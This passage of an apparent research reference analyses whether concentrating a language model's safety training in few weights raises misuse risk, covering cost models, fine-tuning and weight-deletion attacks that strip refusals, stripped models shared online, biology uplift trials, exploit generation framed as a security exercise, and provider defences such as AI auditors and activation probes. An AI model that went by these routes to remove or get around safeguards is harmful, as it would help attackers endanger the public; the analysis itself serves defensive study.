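The answer also depends on the baseline. The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk added compared with not releasing it, while the marginal risk of concentration is the risk added compared with releasing an otherwise identical model whose safety behaviour depends on many weights. The two are easy to confuse. Releasing a model could add a great deal of risk while concentration added none, because people would have fine-tuned its safety away even if it had depended on many weights.

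### A simple cost model

A small cost model, original to this reference and not taken from the literature, makes the premise about cheaper routes more exact. Let each route to a model that no longer refuses have a cost c, which puts money, time, skill and the risk of arrest into one figure in dollars. An actor with budget b succeeds if

b ≥ min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Concentration lowers the cost of one route, deletion. If the cheapest route cost m before and costs m′ now, the actors who gain are those with

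m′ ≤ b < m

There are none if another route is still cheaper than deletion, because then m′ = m. There are also none if nobody's budget lies between m′ and m.

The table covers 1,000 imaginary actors who all want the same open-weight model without its refusals. 600 of them can spend $10, 250 can spend $100, 100 can spend $500 and 50 can spend $5,000. Fine-tuning costs $300 and a reliable set of jailbreaks costs $1,000. Deletion costs $800 if safety is spread out and less if it is concentrated. All these numbers are invented, and the price of fine-tuning is far above what Qi and colleagues paid, so the example may overstate how much concentration matters. The last column assumes that one successful actor posts a stripped copy, which the others can download for $5.

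| Cost of deletion | Cheapest route | Actors who succeed alone | Actors who succeed after one shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | Fine-tuning, $300 | 150 | 1,000 |
| $400 | Fine-tuning, $300 | 150 | 1,000 |
| $200 | Deletion, $200 | 150 | 1,000 |
| $60 | Deletion, $60 | 400 | 1,000 |

Halving the cost of deletion to $400 changes nothing, because fine-tuning is still cheaper. At $200, deletion becomes the cheapest route, but it still doesn't help anyone, because no actor has a budget between $200 and $300. At $60, concentration helps the 250 actors who have $100 each, because they can now afford deletion.

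Once someone shares a stripped copy, concentration makes no difference in any row. The risk then depends on whether at least one person who can afford the cheapest route will share the result. Concentration makes this somewhat more likely because it lets more people afford that route. If each able actor independently has a 1% chance of sharing, the chance that at least one does is 78% with 150 able actors (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) and 98% with 400. The expected number of successes rises from about 812 to about 989, so concentration now adds 177 successes instead of 250. If each actor's chance of sharing is 5%, concentration adds less than one.

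Sharing can also make concentration matter much more. Suppose the developer finds a defence that raises the cost of every way of removing the safety training to $6,000. No actor can afford that, so nobody gets a stripped copy. If concentration then leaves a way to remove the training for $4,000, the 50 richest actors can afford it, and any one of them could supply all 1,000 actors. Concentration would then undo the defence, even though it made no difference when the model was poorly protected. People do share such models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that someone has fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

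The most similar published model is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which covers only hosted assistants. Instead of a fixed amount of effort, it uses a curve that relates the time a novice spends on an attempt to the chance of success, combined with an estimate of how much time novices are willing to spend. A developer calculates the risk without the assistant and with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the marginal risk.

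To measure how much safeguards slow people down, Clymer and colleagues propose paying testers to get round them and recording how many harmful requests the testers fulfil in a given time. This would show how the effort grows with the number of requests, which a single estimate for each route leaves out. A model's safety training only has to be removed once, but someone who needs a new jailbreak for each request has to repeat the work every time, so jailbreaking may be the easiest way to get one answer but a slow way to get a thousand.

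### What a willing model adds

The added harm is the number of actors who get a model to answer, multiplied by the extra chance that each of them does damage because of the model's help, and by the size of that damage. For biological weapons, which dominate this debate, the best direct evidence about novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

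The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial comes fairly close to measuring how much a model with weakened safeguards helps a novice.

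Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. Participants with AI got further through most of the procedures, and 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

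This is good evidence against the idea that any novice with a mid-2025 chatbot could make a virus, but weaker evidence that the models added nothing. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also can't settle the matter for later models. In reflections published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's organisers calls the result a mid-2025 snapshot and notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) uses the participants' conversations and notebooks to examine what went wrong in the DNA task. Of the 77 participants with AI, only 29 reached the hands-on step with the right materials and a workable method, and 12 of those succeeded. Many of the others had followed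 bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

Novices have been held back partly by bad advice and partly by poor manual skill, and better models have been reducing the first problem. Zhang and colleagues found that, on biology problems that need only a computer, novices with mid-2025 models were already 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Manual skill may also matter less in future. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which an OpenAI model wrote a protocol for assembling DNA and ran it on a robot.

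Even a large gain in laboratory skill would not raise the risk of an attack in proportion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Among those who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast would be 0.7%. These are opinions, but they show that respondents saw many other steps between a successful experiment and a disaster. An increase of 0.4 percentage points is still very large for an event of that size.

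The timing of this evidence matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. METR's author suggests running trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if the results get worse, but notes that this works only for releases a company can reverse. The developer of an open-weight model has to judge the harm before release, including what people may do with the model once they have better tools.

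### Accidents have no budget

The cost model does not apply to accidental safety loss. Someone who damages a model's safety by accident is not looking for the cheapest way to do it and won't give up if the price is too high. The expected harm is instead

fine-tuning runs × chance of damage × chance that nobody notices × harm per unnoticed case

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 fine-tuning runs each have a 20% chance of damaging the model's safety training, and that half of the damaged models go unnoticed. About 1,000 damaged models would then be in use. Each might do little harm, because most of their users want nothing dangerous, but some of these models will be answering the public.

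Concentration could matter more for accidental damage than for attacks. An easier way to remove safety training makes no difference to an attacker who already has an even easier one, whereas any increase in the chance of accidental damage adds harm directly. If concentration raised that chance from 20% to 30%, the number of damaged models in use would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. It is unclear whether concentration does raise the chance. When Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights and fine-tuned on harmless examples, the model still lost its refusals, so damage to those weights can't be the whole cause.

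The developer can also test the model's refusals again after fine-tuning, a remedy that would not work against an attacker. If testing cut the chance that damage goes unnoticed from 50% to 10%, only 300 damaged models would stay in use, even with a 30% chance of damage. Testing does not require knowing where in the weights safety sits.

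## Attackers who hold the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals without knowing which weights produce them. This is a strong argument that concentrating safety training in a few weights makes no difference to the misuse of open-weight models. If a developer spreads safety training across the network, deleting a few weights may no longer remove it, but an attacker can fine-tune the model instead.

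The attacker can also work in private for as long as they like, testing the model's refusals after each attempt. The developer has to choose a defence before release, and it has to withstand methods invented afterwards.

For some models, the developer has also published the pretrained weights, so an attacker can avoid the safety training by starting from those. Ponkshe and colleagues could subtract pretrained weights from aligned ones only because both were available. A pretrained model needs some further training before it follows instructions well, but harmless public datasets such as Alpaca exist for this. It doesn't matter to an attacker who starts from the pretrained weights how widely safety is spread across the finished model's weights.

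Casper and colleagues argue that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. This is hard to dispute, because an attacker with unlimited resources could overwrite every weight. Removing safety therefore can't take more resources than training an equally capable model from scratch. Casper and colleagues conclude that practical defences can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that attackers can fine-tune a model to be better at hacking as well as more willing to do it, which could make it more useful to them than a hosted model.

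None of this establishes how much fine-tuning is enough to remove safety training. If an attacker needed ten examples to remove concentrated safety and a million to remove dispersed safety, both could be removed in principle, but concentration would matter a great deal. The argument therefore depends on fine-tuning being cheap whether or not safety is concentrated. Removing Llama 2's safety training this way was certainly cheap.

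### One person strips the model and the rest download it

Most attackers don't need to fine-tune a model, because they can download one whose safeguards someone else has already removed. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The count is rough, because it may include several versions of the same model and misses any stripped copy that its maker didn't tag.

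Some of these models are recent and capable. Stokel-Walker found modified versions of recent releases from the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, some of them marketed for cyberattacks. The maker of one says the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Some companies sell access to a stripped model that they run themselves. One startup offers a modified version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026 that is unusually good at hacking. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that customers can't download the modified weights and have to send their requests to the company. That spares them the cost of the hardware, but it also means a provider can again read requests and close accounts. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models still won't write about self-harm or describe child sexual abuse material.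 The company chose those limits itself, because no US federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards when the product launched, according to *AI安全擔憂之際* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

Casper and colleagues point out that the original developer can make a model much less accessible by no longer offering it, but can't recall existing copies. People also modify those copies and share them across national borders, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible when one causes harm.

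### How close open-weight models are to hosted ones

The danger of a model stripped of its safety training depends on what the model can do. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best hosted one in general ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available hosted model first matched its score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model.

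Gaps of this size have occurred before. By the same measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of tasks that models can complete and put it at about 4.4 months in September.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity, though estimates differ. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap at six to seven months in October. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, close to the best hosted models of April, while the leading hosted models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. A US government evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller gap for the previous version, which came out in June with cyber capabilities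 similar to those of a hosted model from February.

Raschka notes that the true gaps may be larger, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. For misuse, though, a model's absolute level of capability matters more than the gap. In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build sophisticated attacks on its own. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind.

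How much harm will follow is disputed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends an earlier claim that an open release of Mythos would have sped up existing trends without causing a step change in risk. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert had seen little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures came in October, and at the end of that month Lambert still largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it.

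### Sometimes there is little to strip

GLM-5.3 also shows that an attacker may gain little from removing safety training. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but an independent experiment points to the same conclusion.

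*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how a team at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes before the fixes reach users, and the model worked backwards from that code to the flaws. It built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Setup and preliminary testing helped push total spending on Firefox above $100,000, but after that each version cost only about $1,000 in computing.

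The team had not removed the model's safety training. They described the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider they used refused or blocked it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so the limit there was the model's ability rather than its willingness. The location of safety in the weights makes no difference to an attacker like the one this experiment imitated, because refusals never blocked the work.

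### What could still slow attackers down

One argument for spreading safety across more weights is that most people who might misuse a model are not very determined, and even a little extra work would put them off. Alan Woodward, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, similarly says that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that making stripped models available to everyone is different. This is a good argument against distributing stripped copies, but a weaker one for making safety harder to remove, because casual users don't have to remove it themselves once somebody has posted a stripped copy.

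A casual user still needs hardware that can run the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion weights. At two bytes each, they need 640 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Compression can reduce this considerably, and users who buy hosted access don't need the hardware at all. The hardware needed to run a model doesn't depend on how its safety training is spread across the weights.

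A second reply concerns time. If a model's safety training held for even a few weeks after release, defenders could use the model to find and fix flaws before less careful people had an unrestricted copy. Recent experience suggests a much shorter delay. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The startup launched its stripped version on 31 August, about three days after the weights were due. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and by 11 November Stokel-Walker had found someone advertising an unrestricted version.

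Those dates don't show how well the first stripped copies worked, and a good one may take longer to appear. But the two weeks in which only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 probably gave defenders more time than its safety training did afterwards. No study appears to have measured whether good stripped copies appear sooner for models whose safety is more concentrated. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases from the same model families and found no uniform trend in how hard they were to strip.

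Hosting platforms can also remove stripped copies. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed explicitly for offensive hacking. The same uploader still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site in November, available to anyone who accepted its conditions. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and left others.

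Finding the copies is easier than eliminating them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face for hidden malware. Five models carried it, including two advertised as uncensored, and people had downloaded the five 2,428 times in total. Hugging Face disabled them, but one copy stayed live on another platform. Stripped models with tags are easier to find than hidden malware, so a platform could make them much less visible by removing them, but it could not delete the copies people had already saved.

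The ease of removing safety training might matter most for takedowns. Taking down stripped copies of a model could keep them scarce for a while if only a few people can make them, but if thousands can, replacements will appear quickly. Many people evidently can at present, so making safety training somewhat harder to remove would probably not make stripped copies scarce.

Removing safety training can also damage a model's other abilities, but this would protect the public only if the damage were large and hard to avoid. Wei and colleagues found edits to Llama 2 that ended most refusals without reducing accuracy on standard tests. The startup selling the stripped GLM-5.3 says the model's reasoning and coding are unchanged, though the company has a commercial interest in saying so.

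There is better evidence that stripping a model's safety training adds little ability. Young cites an experiment in which it raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found a similar gap in GLM-5.3. The model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after its safety restrictions were removed, but in other tests it turned known browser flaws into working attacks in only 12% of attempts. Some developers filter their training data because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it a dangerous skill it never learned.

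Even with very large models, which are expensive to retrain, having safety training concentrated in few weights probably helps few attackers. Deleting those weights needs no long training run, so it could be open to people who can't afford to fine-tune a model with hundreds of billions of weights. But much of the expense of fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset comes from holding the model in memory, and anyone who runs it has to pay for that too. Low-rank updates reduce the extra memory that training needs. Concentration would therefore help only attackers who can afford to run the model but not to fine-tune it, and they wouldn't need that help if someone richer shared a stripped copy.

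### Which attackers concentration affects

Whether safety training sits in few weights or many barely matters for the most and least capable attackers. A government or an organised criminal group can fine-tune an open-weight model either way. A thief who has stolen a hosted model's weights can fine-tune that model too, and anyone capable of the theft is unlikely to find fine-tuning difficult. People with little skill or money can download a copy with the safety training already removed, or pay for access to one.

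It could help someone with moderate skill and a limited budget who wants a model that nobody has yet stripped of its refusals and shared. This might be a very large model in the first few days after its release, or an obscure one with a specialised ability that popular models lack. For most purposes, that person could use another capable model instead, if one is available without refusals.

As in the cost model, this conclusion would change if developers made fine-tuning harder but left deletion easy. Young cites a test that already gives some evidence of this problem. Direct edits to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 79% to 98% of the time despite defences designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, compared with 99% without them.

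## Customers who fine-tune a model the provider hosts

A customer who uses a fine-tuning API has no direct access to the weights, so they can't find the safety-critical ones and delete them. This is the kind of removal that becomes easiest when safety training sits in few weights.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines defences against malicious fine-tuning, lists what an attacker controls after downloading a model: the data, the training objective, the algorithm, and the size and number of steps. An API customer controls the data and little else. According to Microsoft's Azure guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning* (as of May 2026), customers training on example answers can set the number of examples per step, a multiplier for the step size and the number of passes over the data. Microsoft trains with LoRA, but customers can't set the rank, which is the number of directions the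 update may use.

Even with this limited control, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. Microsoft requires at least ten and tells customers that so few won't noticeably influence the model's responses, which may be true of the skill a customer wants to teach but wasn't true of refusals in that experiment.

The provider can freeze weights, add safe examples to the training data, refuse a dataset, test the trained model, filter its answers and close the customer's account. It can also improve its checks later and apply them to models that customers are already using. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence for this setting, assumes that users may include harmful examples on purpose or by accident. *Surgery* (2026) holds the provider fully responsible for safety because the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's machines, and warns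 of legal liability if safety fails.

### The checks at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks, as they stood in November 2025, for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

The first check comes before training, when Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the scan finds anything above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories.

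Microsoft runs the second check after training. It holds simulated conversations with the model and measures how often the answers contain harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't change the thresholds for either check, even if they have set up their own content filters. According to Microsoft's guide from May 2026, a partly trained model still becomes available only after a safety evaluation.

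The second check matters more for accidental safety loss, because harmless data can weaken refusals and still pass the first check. But none of the four categories obviously covers malware or fraud, both of which Qi and colleagues tested, so a model that had begun to help with either might pass the second check too.

Checks continue once the model is in use. Microsoft filters requests and answers in real time, for both original and fine-tuned models. It also looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a customer is breaking its rules, and customers it contacts about suspected abuse must respond or risk losing service. Only customers who work with a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply to have the filters or monitoring relaxed.

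Providers' checks on fine-tuning can also block honest customers. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes an organisation that wanted to train a classifier and had Microsoft's approval to modify its content filters. The training job still failed because the data contained violent examples, which the organisation considered essential to its classifier.

Testing the finished model can also go wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model failed OpenAI's safety test after training with the same dataset and settings that had passed before. The dataset contained questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. A provider can make its tests stricter only until they block too many customers with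 harmless data.

### An AI model as auditor

Checking training examples one at a time has been shown to miss some harmful datasets, because a dataset can be harmful as a whole even when every example in it looks harmless. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore tried having an AI model investigate the whole fine-tuning job.

They collected eight published attacks and used them to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API. The resulting models got past OpenAI's existing defences. For comparison, they fine-tuned five models for harmless purposes, including one on Alpaca and one on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which received no special training for the task. It could read the customer's data, query the model from before and after fine-tuning,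 run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to anything suspicious it found in the data, and write code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

Egler and colleagues repeated each audit 20 times, which made 160 audits of attacks and 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools. A provider has to choose the score at which it rejects a job. The table gives the share of attack audits that reached that score at different false-alarm rates.

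| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result is the 56.2% in the last row, which is good for attacks that ordinary content screening could not detect. The auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. Most of the models also looked fairly safe on the standard test, so a provider that ran only such a test after training would have missed many of the attacks.

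But that number depends heavily on one audit, since a 1% false-alarm rate across 100 audits of harmless models means a single false alarm. When no false alarms were allowed, detection with the same tools fell to 6.2%. The harmless audits also came from just five models, which can't represent everything that honest customers do. Running ten audits and having another copy of the auditor review them may be more stable. When the auditor could only read the training data and question both models, this caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

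Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most alarms could be false if attacks are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of which are attacks. An auditor with the reported rates would catch five or six of the attacks and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs, so about one alarm in 19 would be real. People would have to review the flagged jobs before the provider closed any accounts.

Subtle unintended damage was the hardest problem. The auditor often gave high scores to models that Egler and colleagues had classed as harmless, sometimes with good reason. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. Qi and colleagues had already found that training on Alpaca can weaken refusals too. With enough tools, the auditor could also get around the refusals of a model that fine-tuning had barely affected.

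Egler and colleagues count these cases as false alarms because the customer meant no harm. That makes sense for deciding whether to close an account, but less so for deciding whether to deploy the model, since a model that has lost its refusals will comply with harmful requests from other users whatever the customer intended. A provider would do better to make the two decisions separately and to compare the fine-tuned model with the original, so that it doesn't blame the customer for weaknesses that were already there.

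### Monitors inside the model

A provider can also read a model's activations while it processes a request. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested this on models trained on data containing disguised harmful content. The base model was Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public, but the defence is meant for hosted models.

The monitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier. It computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer for the last token of a request, then converts that sum into a probability that the request is harmful. The researchers trained one probe on activations from several fine-tuned versions of the model, some harmless and some not. They then tested it on new requests, including some disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data.

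OpenAI's standard moderation tool detected almost none of the disguised requests. The probe detected 96.8% for one kind of disguise and over 99% for each of the others. A leading language model, told to look for hidden content in the requests, was perfectly accurate on most kinds of disguise but only 80.7% accurate on one and 45.8% on another. When the fine-tuned model judged the requests itself, its lowest accuracy was 87.4%, but a provider can't rely on this method because training on the customer's data may have made the model judge badly.

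The probe adds very little computation, and it works on requests to the finished model, so it can catch misuse that screening of the training data missed. The study's main weakness is that nobody tried to defeat the probe. An attacker who knew about it might choose training data that changed the activations it reads. In the study, a probe trained only on undisguised text did poorly on new disguises, and adding one kind of disguise to its training improved it greatly. The results may therefore overstate how well the probe would handle disguises that differ more from those in its training data.

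False alarms are a problem here too. If a probe wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless requests, a customer who sends 10,000 harmless requests a day will set off about 40 false alarms a day. The provider would have to look for a pattern of flagged requests before acting, much as Microsoft's abuse monitoring does.

### Would concentration help the provider?

A provider that knows where a model's safety behaviour sits could protect it by freezing that region during a customer's training, monitoring it for changes, or restoring it afterwards. But if safety depends on few weights or directions, a small update might do more damage.

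Freezing the safety weights has the least support. Wei and colleagues froze far more than the 3% of weights they had identified, and fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples still removed most of Llama 2's refusals.

Monitoring for harmful fine-tuning works, but it doesn't seem to require safety training to sit in few weights. *CANARY* (2026) describes a method that looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning in a model's activations. The paper describes the changes that training makes to a model's weights as high-dimensional and noisy, and therefore hard to interpret on their own. A provider that knew which weights were critical to safety could compare only those, but if fine-tuning can remove refusals while those weights stay frozen, finding them unchanged is no evidence that the model is still safe.

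The probe study found that information about harm was widely spread, as Wei and colleagues had found in Llama 2. The researchers identified the direction in the activations that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, removed it, looked for the next best, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so directions all worked almost as well as the original one, and directions up to about the 300th still did better than chance. This is good for monitoring, since damage to one direction need not destroy the signal in the others.

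Restoring safety is more promising. The provider keeps the original weights, and if it trained with LoRA, it can undo the fine-tuning by removing the correction LoRA added to them. It is harder to restore the refusals while keeping what the model learned from the customer's data, though the *CSULoRA* defence managed this fairly well. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes repairing a fine-tuned model with a single example. A repair this small may be possible because refusals depend on few directions, in which case concentration would help the provider as much as it helps an attacker. But the provider would not need to know which weights are safety-critical to make the repair.

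The argument that concentration makes small updates more damaging is strongest for directions, because an update's rank limits how many directions it can use. If refusals survived every update up to a certain rank, a provider could keep customers' updates within that limit, and refusals would survive whatever data the customers used. If refusals depend on one direction, even a rank-1 update may stop them. Spreading safety over more directions could therefore give a hosted model protection that an open-weight model can't have, because someone with the weights can choose any rank. Nobody appears to have built a model with this protection, and it might also prevent customers from teaching the model anything useful.

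The evidence suggests that concentrating safety in few weights slightly helps the provider. At least one defence that uses an estimated safety subspace has reduced the damage from harmful fine-tuning, and no experiment has shown that a model with more concentrated safety loses its refusals sooner when customers fine-tune it. But such a small advantage would be a poor reason to concentrate safety on purpose. The checks with the best results so far, the auditor and the probe, don't require the provider to identify which weights produce the refusals.

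### A shrinking market

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, the best-known of this kind. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it excluded customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen eight days after the January cutoff.

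An email from OpenAI to customers, which one of them posted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, says the company is winding down its whole fine-tuning platform. OpenAI did not present this as a safety measure. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI said its newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning.

Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. Its list in May 2026 included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Microsoft extended the life of fine-tuned GPT-4o models until 31 March 2027, but only for customers who had signed up by the end of March 2026. The newest OpenAI model on the list was GPT-5, from August 2025. Customers needed approval for access to it, even after Microsoft moved it out of preview that month. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5 from its own API on 11 December 2026 and recommends later models instead.

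Microsoft's GPT-5 customers use reinforcement fine-tuning, in which they supply a way to grade the model's answers instead of supplying example answers. Egler and colleagues tested only training on examples, so their detection rates may not apply to reinforcement fine-tuning. Restricting access to approved customers adds a check on who is asking before the provider sees any data.

In 2024, Google also offered fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and Anthropic announced that customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, through Amazon's Bedrock service. Egler and colleagues cite both as examples of fine-tuning APIs, but the companies' offerings may have changed by the end of 2026. Microsoft's list in May included Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, alongside other models with public weights.

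These changes reduce the number of people who could misuse a leading hosted model by fine-tuning it. OpenAI and Microsoft, at least, now mostly limit fine-tuning to older models or approved customers. An attacker who wants to fine-tune a model freely is more likely to choose one with open weights.

### Services that hand over the weights

Some companies fine-tune open-weight models for customers through services much like the APIs described so far. Microsoft has added several such models to its own fine-tuning service, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Its checks can prevent a customer from running a harmful version on Microsoft's machines, but anyone can download the original model and fine-tune it elsewhere. An older version of Microsoft's terms, *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, did rule out downloading a model that a customer had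 fine-tuned through its pay-as-you-go service.

Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers more freedom. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as a service that supplies the hardware and manages the training of open-weight models, from small ones to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. Customers write the training program themselves, choosing the data, the training steps and, according to VentureBeat, the loss function, which determines what the training rewards. Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure* adds that customers can download the results. In July 2026, the company released its own first model, Inkling, for fine-tuning on Tinker and as a free download, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

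A risk assessment should group a service like this with open weights. The company can still monitor the training and refuse customers, which is worth doing. But once a customer downloads the fine-tuned model, the company has no more control over it than over any other open-weight model. A refused customer can also download the same starting model and train it on rented hardware.

Tinker may even make concentration matter less for open-weight models. Customers pay by the amount of text they train on and don't need to buy or manage hardware, which leaves fewer people who can run a very large model but can't afford to fine-tune it.

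## Safety lost by accident in ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, often seriously damages its refusals of harmful requests, even though the developer isn't trying to change them. This is surprising if refusals depend on a few directions among billions, because unrelated training should then almost always miss them. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, and the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

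If a fine-tuning update points in a random direction, concentrating the safety mechanism in few directions makes no difference, on average, to how much the update damages it. A change along those directions does more damage, but less of the update falls along them, and the two effects cancel out.

### What a random update would do

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculate the average damage from a small update in a random direction:

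expected damage = η² · Tr(F) / (2n)

The update has size η, and the model has n weights. Damage is the fall in the average log-probability the model gives its safe answers. F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities of those answers respond to small changes in the weights. It has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own strength. Moving the weights a short distance x along a direction of strength s does damage of ½ · s · x². The trace, Tr(F), is the sum of the strengths.

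On average, a random update's squared length is split equally among all directions, with η²/n along each. A direction of strength s therefore contributes ½ · s · η²/n, and summing over all directions gives the formula.

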